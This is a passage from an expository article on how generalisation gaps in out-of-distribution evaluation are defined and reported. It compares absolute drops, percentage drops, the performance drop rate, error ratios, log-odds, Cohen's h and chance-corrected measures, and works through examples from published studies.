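# Reporting generalisation gaps in out-of-distribution evaluation

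## What a generalisation gap is and how it is reported

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of examples and test it on examples it has not seen. In an ordinary test, they hold back a random part of the original data, so the training and test examples come from the same source. In out-of-distribution evaluation, they take the test examples from a different source, such as another hospital, a later year or a new style of picture. Most models score lower on these examples, and papers usually report the drop as one number, the generalisation gap. For example, an image classifier that gets 90% of the held-back images right and 75% of the images from a new source has a gap of 15 percentage points by the simplest calculation.

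The subtraction is simple, but the result is much harder to interpret because the new images may be more difficult for any model or contain a different mix of classes. The term "generalisation gap" also has at least three meanings.

### Training and test distributions

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the training data as independent draws from one probability distribution, P_train(X, Y), over inputs X and their labels Y, and the test data as draws from a second, P_test(X, Y). If the two distributions are equal, the data are independent and identically distributed (IID), which most learning algorithms assume. If they differ, there is a distribution shift. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

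By this definition, any difference between the training and test distributions counts, however slight. A recommender system trained on American users faces a shift when it serves other countries, as does an image recogniser trained on photographs and tested on paintings. No model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so every OOD evaluation presupposes some limit on how much the two distributions differ. The label "OOD" covers very different things. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts 29 OOD datasets by what changes in them, with categories that include artificial image corruption, backgrounds, camera locations and the demographics of the people pictured. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of deductive reasoning in language models, the OOD problems are the more difficult ones.

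### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors as P(X)P(Y | X) or as P(Y)P(X | Y), and the standard names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

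In *label shift*, the label frequencies P(Y) change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Medical researchers call this prevalence shift, where prevalence is the share of positive cases, and it can be very large. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

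*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines *concept shift* as a change in P(Y | X), so that the same input would get a different label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe health centres that apply slightly different grading scales to their scans. A model can score lower under concept shift because it faithfully reproduces the labels it learned. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than calibrating the labels or annotating the data again.

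The fourth kind concerns groups within the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own weight. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also occurs in training, but the weights differ. For example, one of their classifiers of land use in satellite images is 55.3% accurate on the Americas and 32.8% accurate on Africa, though its training data include both regions. They distinguish this from *domain generalisation*, where no test domain occurs in training, as when a tumour detector is used at a new hospital.

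A subpopulation shift can produce a gap even if the model's accuracy on each group stays the same. Suppose the classifier with the 90% score gets 95% right on group A and 45% on group B, and that group B makes up a tenth of the ID test set. If group B makes up four tenths of the OOD test set, the average falls to 75%. The whole 15-point gap comes from the change in group proportions, and the classifier was already weak on group B in the ID test set.

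These categories overlap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide subpopulation shift into four basic types, one of which, class imbalance, is a change in label frequencies, or label shift. The other three are a spurious correlation that holds only in training, an attribute that is rare in training, and an attribute that is missing from training. Real datasets also tend to combine several shifts. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of young patients and then used in clinics with older patients and weaker scanners. Image quality and anatomy both change, and the model may also have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) has a separate category for such mixed cases, because the right correction depends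 on the type of shift. A single gap combines the effects of all the shifts, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Three quantities with one name

In learning theory the generalisation gap is older than the interest in distribution shift. It is the difference between how well a model does on its training examples and how well it does on new examples from the same distribution, and so a measure of overfitting. With a second distribution in play the term loses its footing. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) observes that even the definition of the gap is then unclear. Three subtractions are in circulation:

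- training score minus ID test score
- training score minus OOD test score
- ID test score minus OOD test score

If the example classifier scores 99% on its own training images, the three gaps are 9, 24 and 15 points. The second gap is always the sum of the other two, so it combines ordinary overfitting with the change in accuracy between the two test sets.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, computed all three. They trained many versions of three small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. They tested each version on clean images, corrupted images and sequences of slightly perturbed images. They asked whether quantities a developer can compute before seeing the shifted images correctly rank the models by gap. They kept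 the training-to-shifted gap because earlier benchmarks used a train-test gap, and added the clean-to-shifted gap to isolate how much performance drops on shifted images.

The results depend on which gap is used. One candidate measure, adaptive sharpness, is how steeply the training loss rises after a small change to the model's weights. Pooled over the three architectures, its rank correlation with the training-to-corrupted gap is 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With the clean-to-corrupted gap, the correlation is 0.10. Adaptive sharpness also has a correlation of 0.35 with the plain overfitting gap, which suggests that much of its apparent ability to predict damage from corruption was an ability to predict overfitting. For another measure, a theoretical error bound that includes how far the weights have moved since the start of training, the correlation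 changes sign between the two gaps, from −0.10 to 0.15. The broad pattern across families of measures remains when the gap is switched, but it is weaker.

Two invented models show how the disagreement arises.

| | Training | ID test | OOD test | Training − ID | Training − OOD | ID − OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99 | 90 | 75 | 9 | 24 | 15 |
| Model B | 88 | 86 | 68 | 2 | 20 | 18 |

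Model B has the smaller training-to-OOD gap because it did not fit its training data very well. It loses more than A between the two test sets and ends up seven points lower on the OOD data. Nakai and colleagues warn that someone who picks the model with the smallest training-to-OOD gap may pick one that is worse on both kinds of data.

The sign of the gap also depends on convention. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reverses the order by subtracting the average accuracy during training on each task from the final test accuracy. That average includes the first batches, before the model has learned the task, so the gap should be positive, and a negative gap is a warning sign.

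Work on distribution shift mostly uses the third subtraction, ID test score minus OOD test score. From here on, the unqualified term "generalisation gap" means this difference. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* and Niv and Rabin's *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) both define it this way.

### Why report a gap as well as the OOD score

For someone about to use a model on new data, the OOD score matters most because it estimates how well the model will do there. The gap is meant to measure how much the shift lowered the score. An OOD score of 75% could belong to a model that scored 76% in distribution or to one that scored 90%. Work on handling the shift could recover some of the second model's loss, but the first case calls for a better model or an easier task.

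The gap and the out-of-distribution score cannot replace each other, as the results of Niv and Rabin show. They compared three neural-network designs on graphs, and one of their tests used handwritten digits in colours that did not occur in training. With standard training, a message-passing network fell from 78.84% to 28.74%, a gap of about 50 points, and a network built purely on attention fell from 46.38% to 23.43%, a gap of about 23. Judged by the gap, the second network is more than twice as robust, yet it scores lower on the new colours and far lower on the old ones. A third design, which combines both mechanisms, went from 89.32% to 87.03%, so it had the highest scores and the smallest gap. A small gap is good only if the scores are also respectable, because a model that guesses at random among the ten digits scores about 10% on both test sets and has no gap.

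Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both ID and OOD scores because the two tend to rise together across many models, so a new training method may raise the OOD score merely by making the model better overall. If the example classifier improves from 75% to 78% on the OOD images and from 90% to 93% on the ID images, the gain is real, but the gap is still 15 points.

A reader also cannot infer the size of the gap from the presence of a shift. In a dataset of driving scenes, Koh and colleagues found no substantial drop in performance across changes of weather, time and location when the task was to name the kinds of object in view. They left such datasets out of their benchmark, WILDS, so its gaps are large partly because they selected datasets with large gaps. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two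 chest X-ray classifiers in directions that cannot affect the output. A statistical monitor of those representations detected a shift in all six trials, but the change in prediction error was negligible.

### The choices behind the number

Koh and colleagues call measuring a performance drop "a crucial but subtle question". Any reported gap depends on at least five choices, and each changes how the 90% and 75% scores are interpreted.

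The *baseline* is the score from which the author subtracts the out-of-distribution score. If a model scores 90% on held-out data from the training distribution and 75% on data from a new source, using the first score as the baseline gives a gap of 15 points. But if a model trained on data from the new source reaches only 80% there, 5 points is arguably the fairer estimate of how much the shift lowered the score. Koh and colleagues use four different kinds of baseline in the gaps they list for their ten datasets, because the ideal comparison often needed more labelled data than they had.

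The reported gap also depends on the *formula*. The same two scores, 90% and 75%, can be reported as a drop of 15 points, a loss of 16.7% of the baseline, or an error rate two and a half times as high (25% against 10%). A reader who sees "a 17% drop" therefore has to find out which of these the author computed.

The *metric* determines which kinds of loss can be detected. Accuracy depends on the model's decision threshold, whereas the area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on whether positive cases get higher scores than negative ones. If a shift lowers every score by the same amount, accuracy can fall from 90% to 75% while the AUC stays the same. Badea and colleagues included such an intervention in their study and noted that it leaves the AUC unchanged by design. Metrics also differ in scale. In WILDS, the model that estimates wealth from satellite images has a gap of 0.15, but this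 is a fall in a correlation coefficient from 0.60 to 0.45 and is not comparable to a 15-point fall in accuracy.

Whether a 15-point gap is large depends on the comparison models. If other classifiers with 90% accuracy on the ID images typically reach 65% on the new ones, this classifier is unusually robust. If they typically reach 85%, it is less robust than it should be.

The last choice is the *sample*, which covers the test items, their source or sources, and the number of training runs. OOD test sets are often small, especially when they consist of one rare group. In *ODP-Bench*, the OOD test set for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 180 images. A score of 75% on 180 images has a 95% margin of error of about six points, so even if the baseline is known to be exactly 90%, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 21 points.

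## The percentage drop from the in-distribution score

The percentage drop expresses a loss as a share of the score the model started with. If B is the baseline, here the ID score, and O is the OOD score, then

percentage drop = (B − O) / B = 1 − O/B

The ratio O/B is the share of performance retained, so the drop and the retained share add up to 100%. The example classifier, with its drop of 16.7%, retains 75/90, or 83.3%. The largest possible drop is 100%, when the model gets nothing right on the new data. A gain can exceed 100%, so a model that goes from 20% to 100% has a drop of −400%.

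Authors use similar names for different calculations. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "accuracy drop" as either an absolute or a percentage difference, and gives "a 20% accuracy drop" as an example. For a model with a baseline of 50%, that could mean an OOD score of 30% or 40%. In *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), the "Drop Rate" is the net loss of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so it is an absolute drop. A fall from 30% to 15% is a Drop Rate of 15% and a percentage drop of 50%.

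### Six image datasets tested against each other

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros used the percentage drop to measure how well object recognisers carry over from one collection of photographs to another. They chose six collections with labelled cars and people, trained a classifier on each, and tested every classifier on all six. Each classifier learned from 500 images with the object and 2,000 without, and each test used 50 images with the object and 1,000 without. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks the images with the object ahead of the rest, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. A random ranking would score about 5%.

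The table gives each classifier's score on its own dataset's test, its mean score on the other five tests, and the percentage drop between them.

| Training set | Cars: own test | Cars: other tests | Drop | People: own test | People: other tests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% | 16.1 | 12.8 | 20% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% | 26.6 | 11.5 | 57% |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% | 20.7 | 27.1 | −31% |
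| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% | 20.7 | 33.9 | −63% |
| Caltech101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% | 99.6 | 25.0 | 75% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% | 78.4 | 29.8 | 62% |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |

Torralba and Efros concluded that little generalisation was taking place beyond each dataset. Their mean scores support this, falling from 53.4 on the same dataset to 27.5 on the others for cars, and from 43.7 to 23.4 for people. But the percentage drop is a poor guide to which training set best prepares a classifier for unfamiliar photographs. The SUN09 car classifier drops by 30% and the ImageNet one by 40%, yet the ImageNet classifier scores 34.4 on the other datasets and the SUN09 classifier only 19.8. ImageNet has the larger drop because its classifier started at 57.4. Even the Caltech101 classifier, which drops by 73%, scores higher on the other datasets than the SUN09 classifier.

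Each row also averages over a different set of tests, because it leaves out the test from the classifier's own dataset. SUN09 has the hardest test for cars, on which classifiers trained on the other five datasets average 10.6. That test counts towards ImageNet's average but not towards SUN09's. On the four tests that are new to both classifiers, ImageNet's averages about 40 and SUN09's about 21, and the drops become 30% and 25%. About half of the difference between the two published drops therefore came from the choice of tests.

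For recognising people, the ImageNet classifier has a drop of −63%, which makes it look as if it works better on unfamiliar data. The average behind that figure includes its scores of 76.7 on Caltech101 and 61.0 on MSRC, which Torralba and Efros identify as the easiest datasets. It scored 8.9 on SUN09, 11.1 on LabelMe and 11.8 on PASCAL, and averaging only those three gives a drop of 49%. Leaving out Caltech101 and MSRC also changes the PASCAL classifier's drop from −31% to 41%.

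### Averaging several percentage drops

The percentage drop in the bottom row of the table is calculated from the mean scores. For people, mean scores of 43.7 and 23.4 give a drop of 47%, but the mean of the six percentages above it in the column is 20%.

Both calculations are correct, but they weight the classifiers differently. If classifier i has baseline Bᵢ, OOD score Oᵢ and percentage drop Dᵢ, then

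1 − ΣOᵢ / ΣBᵢ = Σ (Bᵢ / ΣBⱼ) · Dᵢ

The drop computed from mean scores (a ratio of means) is thus an average of the individual drops, weighted by each classifier's share of the total baseline. Caltech101 and MSRC have such high baselines for people that together they account for 68% of the weight, and their drops are 75% and 62%. The plain average (a mean of ratios) gives every classifier a weight of one sixth, so the large negative values from ImageNet and PASCAL pull the result down.

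Torralba and Efros also ran a detection task, in which the program has to find the object among 20,000 candidate regions. The two calculations differ on all four tasks, and they differ most for classifying people.

| Task | Drop from mean scores | Mean of the six drops |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, classification | 48% | 40% |
| Cars, detection | 38% | 34% |
| People, classification | 47% | 20% |
| People, detection | 36% | 31% |

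The 38% for car detection corrects the published table, which lists 48% although its mean scores, 72.4 and 44.8, give 38%. Readers can find such an error only if a paper reports the scores along with the percentage.

Neither average is always better. The ratio of means gives more weight to models with higher baselines, which here are the ones with the easiest in-distribution tests. The mean of ratios weights the models equally, but one extreme value can change it a lot because negative drops have no fixed limit. The choice matters only when baselines differ, so for one classifier with one baseline, averaging the five OOD scores first or the five percentages first gives the same result.

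### The lost starting level

Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, repeated this kind of test with newer image features and objected to the percentage drop. A drop of 75% from a score of 100, they argued, does not mean the same as a drop of 75% from a score of 25. The one is a loss of 75 points and the other of less than 19. They proposed a cross-dataset measure, CD, to replace it:

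CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Mean Others) / 100))

"Self" is the score on the classifier's own test and "Mean Others" is the average score on the other tests, both on a scale from 0 to 100. CD does separate their two cases, with values of 0.68 and 0.55. But it depends only on the difference between the scores and always rises with it, so it ranks models the same way as the absolute drop. It also doesn't reflect the starting score, so a fall from 90 to 75 and a fall from 30 to 15 both give a CD of 0.54.

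The scale is also misleading. CD can only run from about 0.27 to 0.73, because the difference can only run from −100 to 100, but Tommasi and colleagues describe it as a value between 0 and 1 that signals a more significant bias as it approaches 1. A classifier that falls from a perfect score to zero gets 0.73. CD is nearly linear within its range, and ten points of difference change it by between 0.02 and 0.025. It falls below 0.5 only when the score elsewhere is higher than the score on the home test, though they say that a very low home score can produce such a value.

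Tommasi and colleagues give the example of classifiers that recognise cows from hand-designed image features. The score of the classifier trained on ETH80, a set of laboratory photographs, fell from 29.8 to an average of 2.2, a drop of 92.6%. The score of the one trained on MSRCORID, another collection, fell from about 53 to about 9, a drop of 82.0%. The percentage drop is larger for ETH80, but CD is larger for MSRCORID, at 0.61 compared with 0.57. Tommasi and colleagues credit CD with taking the higher in-distribution score into account, but the plain differences, 28 points for ETH80 and 43 for MSRCORID, give the same order as CD.

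The objection is sound, and another of their results illustrates it better. When they replaced the hand-designed features with features from a neural network, the ETH80 cow classifier's score rose from 29.8 to 91.9 on ETH80 and from 2.2 to 5.6 on other datasets. The percentage drop barely moved, from 92.6% to 93.9%, so it does not reflect the tripling of the in-distribution score. CD rose from 0.57 to 0.70, which they interpret as a worse bias. Only the separate scores on the four test sets show that the classifier improved on all of them but is still close to useless outside ETH80.

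A model may also keep part of its starting score just by guessing. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the example of a test with two equally common classes, where guessing scores 50%. A fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% are both drops of 16.7%, but the first model has lost its entire margin above chance, while the second has lost 35.2% of its margin. Grisi and colleagues therefore divide the drop by the starting score minus the chance score. This correction matters a great deal for yes-or-no questions and very little where guessing scores close to zero.

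*CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, bases its robustness score on both the retained share and how far the model's score on the altered charts falls below 100%. Two models that retain the same share can therefore get different robustness scores, but a reader can't tell how much of a robustness score comes from the shift and how much from the model's general ability.

### The performance drop rate

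Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptBench*, gave the percentage drop the name by which research on language models now knows it, the performance drop rate (PDR). Their benchmark, since renamed PromptRobust, keeps the test items and alters the instruction that comes with them, for example by adding typing errors or swapping in synonyms. The formula is

PDR = 1 − (total score with the altered instruction) / (total score with the original instruction)

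The calculation is the same as in 2011, except that the baseline is the score on the original instruction instead of the score on the in-distribution test. Zhu and colleagues preferred it to the absolute drop because their tasks use different metrics and their models start from different scores. Accuracy on a classification task and BLEU, a measure of word overlap for translations, have no common unit, but the drop in either can be expressed as a percentage of the starting score.

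They then averaged PDRs over prompts, models and datasets. This is a mean of ratios, so it has the weakness described above. In one experiment they gave Vicuna instructions that had been altered to mislead another model, T5. For one type of alteration the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. No single PDR can exceed 1, so a spread that wide requires at least one value below −10. In that case the altered instruction scored more than eleven times as much as the original, which is possible only if the original scored below about 9%. Zhu and colleagues interpret a similar average, −0.70, as an unexpected improvement in Vicuna, but a few original instructions that hardly worked would produce the same figure.

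PDR is still used, but readers have to watch for variations. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compute PDR from dataset totals and then report a "PDR improvement", the percentage by which a repair method lowers the PDR. Their best method has an improvement of 59.2%, lowering the average PDR from about 12.6% to 5.1%. For a model with 80% accuracy on clean instructions, this would raise accuracy on altered ones from about 70% to 76%, a six-point gain that looks much larger when reported as a percentage of the PDR.

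Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, apply PDR to summaries and report its absolute value, so a gain looks the same as a loss. For their own method on news articles, the values for three kinds of alteration are 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057. Their mean is 0.0026, but the table gives 0.0012, which would be the average if the two smaller changes had the opposite sign to the largest. Li and colleagues use the lower figure to report an 81% reduction in PDR compared with a rival method. Averaging the sizes of the changes would make the reduction about 60%. They score summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures wording shared with a reference summary, and they caution that a high PDR on biomedical texts may partly reflect valid rewording.

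### Dataset totals and single items

In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) object that PDR is asymmetric, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives a PDR of −700%, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 87.5%. They also object that PDR is undefined when the original score is zero and the new one is not. Researchers who average PDRs leave such cases out, which can bias the result. Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead, which is a difference between two transformed proportions.

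However, they apply PDR to individual questions rather than dataset totals, comparing the score on each question's original wording with the average score over several altered versions. This choice affects how serious the objections are.

For dataset totals, the asymmetry is usually small. In the tests by Ackerman and colleagues, one model's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 20% to 18%. That is a PDR of 10%, and the reverse change would be −11%. The asymmetry grows when the two scores are far apart. ImageNet's person classifier, which went from 20.7 to 33.9, has a PDR of −63%, but a fall from 33.9 to 20.7 would give 39%. The PDR for a dataset total is undefined only if the model gets nothing right on the whole baseline test, in which case its score could not fall any further.

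When the PDR is averaged over single items, the undefined cases are the main problem. Another model in the same study answered only 13% of the factual questions correctly, so its original score is zero on 87% of the items. A value like −700% can't occur when each answer is simply right or wrong, as in all three of the study's datasets. An item's original score is then either 0, which makes the PDR zero or undefined, or 1, which keeps it between 0 and 100%. Extreme negative values can occur only if answers can get partial credit, such as a score for word overlap.

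Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. When the questions are reworded, it gets 12 of those 60 wrong and 12 of the other 40 right, so its accuracy is still 60%.

- The PDR from dataset totals is 0.
- The average over the 60 items with a correct original answer is 12/60, or 20%.
- Ackerman and colleagues count an item that is wrong in both versions as a PDR of zero, which adds 28 items and gives 12/88, or 13.6%.

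The item averages include every loss and ignore every gain, which some authors intend. *StabilityBench* (2026) has a "Bait Degradation Rate", the share of a model's correct answers that turn wrong after a misleading exchange. *XYEval* (2026) tests whether AI agents follow bad advice. It also restricts one of its measures to tasks that the model solves without the advice, on the grounds that a failure can't be firmly attributed to the advice if the model also fails without it.

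The share of correct answers that become wrong is a reasonable measure of how fragile individual answers are, but it is not the change in the score, and chance alone can produce such losses. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will lose about half of its correct answers the second time, even if the questions stay the same. Repeating the original test would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

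Averaging PDR over single examples is also easy to get wrong. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) does this, but its printed formula divides the original score by the altered one. Under that formula, an answer that changes from wrong to right counts as a drop of 100%, and one that changes from right to wrong requires division by zero. This is probably a misprint, and the paper's main results use a different measure, the consistency of the answers.

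Averaging the percentage drop over items requires each item in both an in-distribution and an OOD version. A perturbed benchmark has these pairs, but a test set from another hospital contains different patients, so the drop can only be calculated from the total scores. Items whose percentage drop is undefined are therefore not a concern for most distribution shifts. The objections about the starting level and chance performance still apply, as does the asymmetry when the OOD test is much easier.

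### Where the percentage works well

The percentage drop is the right summary for a shift that removes the same share of successes from every model. Suppose a faulty scanner makes one image in six unreadable, and no model gets an unreadable image right. A model with 90% accuracy falls to 75%, and one with 60% falls to 50%. The absolute drops are 15 and 10 points, so the weaker model appears to handle the shift better. The percentage drop is 16.7% for both models, which matches the one in six images that became unreadable.

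The percentage drop also reduces the advantage that weak models have in an absolute comparison. In Niv and Rabin's test with recoloured digits, the message-passing network lost 50 points and the much weaker attention network lost 23. As percentages of the in-distribution scores, the losses are 64% and 49%, so the attention network still has the smaller loss, but by a much narrower margin.

The percentage has no unit, so it can describe losses on different metrics, as long as a score of zero means no performance. On the WILDS wealth data, correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.45, a drop of 25%, compared with a 16.7% drop in accuracy for the example classifier. Which loss is worse depends on what the predictions are for. If the authors also report the baseline, readers can calculate the OOD score.

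## Other ways to compare the two scores, and how they reorder models

The percentage drop is one of several formulas for combining an ID score and an OOD score into one number, and these formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders. In an invented example with three classifiers, model A falls from 95% ID accuracy to 85% OOD accuracy, B from 80% to 68%, and C from 50% to 41%. The last row of the table assumes a test with four possible answers, where guessing scores 25%.

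| Measure | A | B | C | Smallest loss first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 12 points | 9 points | C, A, B |
| Percentage drop | 10.5% | 15.0% | 18.0% | A, B, C |
| Error ratio | 3.00 | 1.60 | 1.18 | C, B, A |
| Log-odds difference | 1.21 | 0.63 | 0.36 | C, B, A |
| Cohen's h | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 | C, B, A |
| Percentage drop, corrected for chance | 14.3% | 21.8% | 36.0% | A, B, C |

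C comes first on four of the six measures, although it gets 59% of the OOD items wrong. A has by far the best OOD score but the worst error ratio. These results are all correct, and they differ because the measures rest on different assumptions about what a shift does to a model and are suited to different questions.

### What each measure assumes

In the formulas below, ID and OOD stand for the two accuracies, written as fractions between 0 and 1.

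absolute drop = ID − OOD

The absolute drop gives every lost point the same weight, whatever the starting score. It suits a shift that makes every model fail on the same items, all of which they used to get right. For example, if all three models get a particular tenth of the test images right, blacking out those images lowers each score by ten points. The absolute drop is also the number of extra errors per 100 cases. A makes 10 more than you would expect from its ID score, B makes 12 more and C makes 9 more. The OOD scores give the total errors per 100 cases, which are 15, 32 and 59.

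error ratio = (1 − OOD) / (1 − ID)

The error ratio is appropriate when a shift multiplies every model's errors by the same factor. It matters to someone who has planned around the ID error rate. A clinic with enough staff to correct A's 5 errors per 100 scans would have to correct 15 under the shift, while C's errors would grow by only 18%. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022) uses this ratio for tissue images, dividing the average error on nine kinds of corrupted image by the error on clean ones.

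The ratio becomes unstable when the ID error rate is close to zero. In tests by Ackerman and colleagues, two language models each lost two points of accuracy on altered yes-or-no reading questions. Flan-UL2 fell from 97% to 95% and Llama 3 from 89% to 87%, which gives error ratios of 1.67 and 1.18. But the published accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, so Flan-UL2's true ratio could be from 1.3 to 2.2.

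log-odds difference = ln(ID / (1 − ID)) − ln(OOD / (1 − OOD))

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and 95% means 19 to 1. The logarithm of the odds can serve as a scale of ability. In the Rasch model, which test designers use for exams, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. If a shift makes every question harder by the same amount, all models lose the same log-odds. Such a shift, if it took B from 80% to 68%, would take A from 95% to 91% and C from 50% to 35%. By that standard, A's fall to 85% is larger than expected and C's fall to 41% is smaller.

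The log-odds difference equals the logarithm of the error ratio plus the logarithm of ID/OOD, so it reflects both the growth in errors and the loss of correct answers. The error ratio contributes 1.10 of A's 1.21, but slightly less than half of C's difference.

The Rasch interpretation fails if the items vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model has log-odds of 3 on half the items and −3 on the other half, so it gets about 95% of the first half and 5% of the second half right, and scores 50% overall. If every item becomes harder by one log-odds unit, its accuracy falls only to about 45%. The log-odds difference calculated from the total scores is 0.20 instead of 1.

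Cohen's h = 2 arcsin(√ID) − 2 arcsin(√OOD)

This measure also stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but it stays finite. A fall from 100% to 99% gives an h of 0.20 but an infinite log-odds difference. Statisticians use the arcsine transformation because it makes the sampling error of a proportion roughly the same whatever the proportion's value. Equal values of h are therefore about equally easy to detect with the same number of test items, though not necessarily equally harmful.

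Ackerman and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so that a loss is negative, and divide by π to get a scale from −1 to 1. They prefer h to the percentage drop partly because it has thresholds for the size of an effect. By Cohen's usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so A has a small effect even though its errors have tripled. A clinic can't use these general thresholds to decide whether it can accept three times as many errors.

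chance-corrected drop = (ID − OOD) / (ID − g)

Here g is the accuracy of random guessing. Grisi and colleagues use this correction, which has a simple interpretation if a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With four possible answers, A's scores then mean that it knows 93% of the answers in distribution and 80% out of distribution, while C knows 33% and 21%. The corrected drops of 14.3% and 36.0% are the shares of this knowledge that the models lose. On a yes-or-no test, C's starting score would be no better than guessing, so it would have no knowledge to lose and the formula would divide by zero.

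Correcting for guessing can reverse the order of two models. If one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% and another's falls from 40% to 34%, the percentage drops are 16.7% and 15%. With four possible answers per question, the corrected drops are 23% and 40%. The error ratio doesn't need this correction, because the correction divides both error rates by the same number.

### Ceilings and floors

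The orders differ largely because accuracy has limits, so models that start at different levels have different amounts of room to fall. C can lose at most 50 points, and its error ratio can't exceed 2, because its error rate can only rise from 50% to 100%. Even if C got every OOD item wrong, its error ratio would be lower than A's, which is 3 and could have been as high as 20. The absolute drop and the error ratio therefore tend to favour models with low ID scores, while the percentage drop tends to favour models with high ones.

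A model can lose accuracy only on questions it originally answered correctly, so a low-scoring model has little room to drop. Ackerman and colleagues' results on factual questions show this floor effect. Of their seven language models, Flan-T5-XXL had the lowest accuracy, 13%, and it scored the same on the altered questions. Llama 3 had the largest drop, from 37% to 33%, but it still answered two and a half times as many altered questions correctly as Flan-T5-XXL.

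Ashury-Tahan and colleagues avoid this by comparing the answers instead of the scores. They gave nine language models 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 versions that changed the wording, the examples or other details. A question counts as consistent only if the model gives the same answer every time, so a model that switches from one wrong answer to another counts as inconsistent. Stronger models do better on this measure, and accuracy explains 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

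High accuracy produces some consistency, because a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model would get all 24 versions right if its successes were independent. At 96% accuracy, that is 0.96²⁴, or 38%. On a set of film reviews where the models scored between 95% and 97%, their actual consistency was between 81% and 94%. The researchers conclude that the link between performance and robustness is much stronger than high scores alone would produce.

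However, the independence assumption makes it too easy for a model to exceed the formula's prediction. A model that always gets the same 80% of questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest is perfectly consistent, while the formula predicts 0.5% consistency. Accuracy doesn't determine consistency either. Two versions of the gpt-oss model were one point apart in accuracy on a reading test, but their consistency was 78% and 56%.

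Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they compare the health of two groups. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant mortality in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between the Black and White rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but the difference divided by the White rate rose from 0.64 to 1.07. Moonesinghe and Beckles show that the absolute and relative measures can move in opposite directions only if both rates rise or both fall.

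When a model improves over time, its error rates usually fall on both test sets. If B and A were successive versions of one model, the absolute drop would shrink from 12 points to 10 while the error ratio rose from 1.6 to 3.0. A reader who saw only the drop could conclude that the newer version was more robust, while one who saw only the ratio could conclude that it was less robust. Relative measures can also disagree with each other. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that relative inequality depends on whether one counts the people with a disease or those without it, which is like choosing between the error ratio and the percentage drop. Reviews of health inequality typically recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*,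 but many studies report only relative ones.

### Dividing by a reference model

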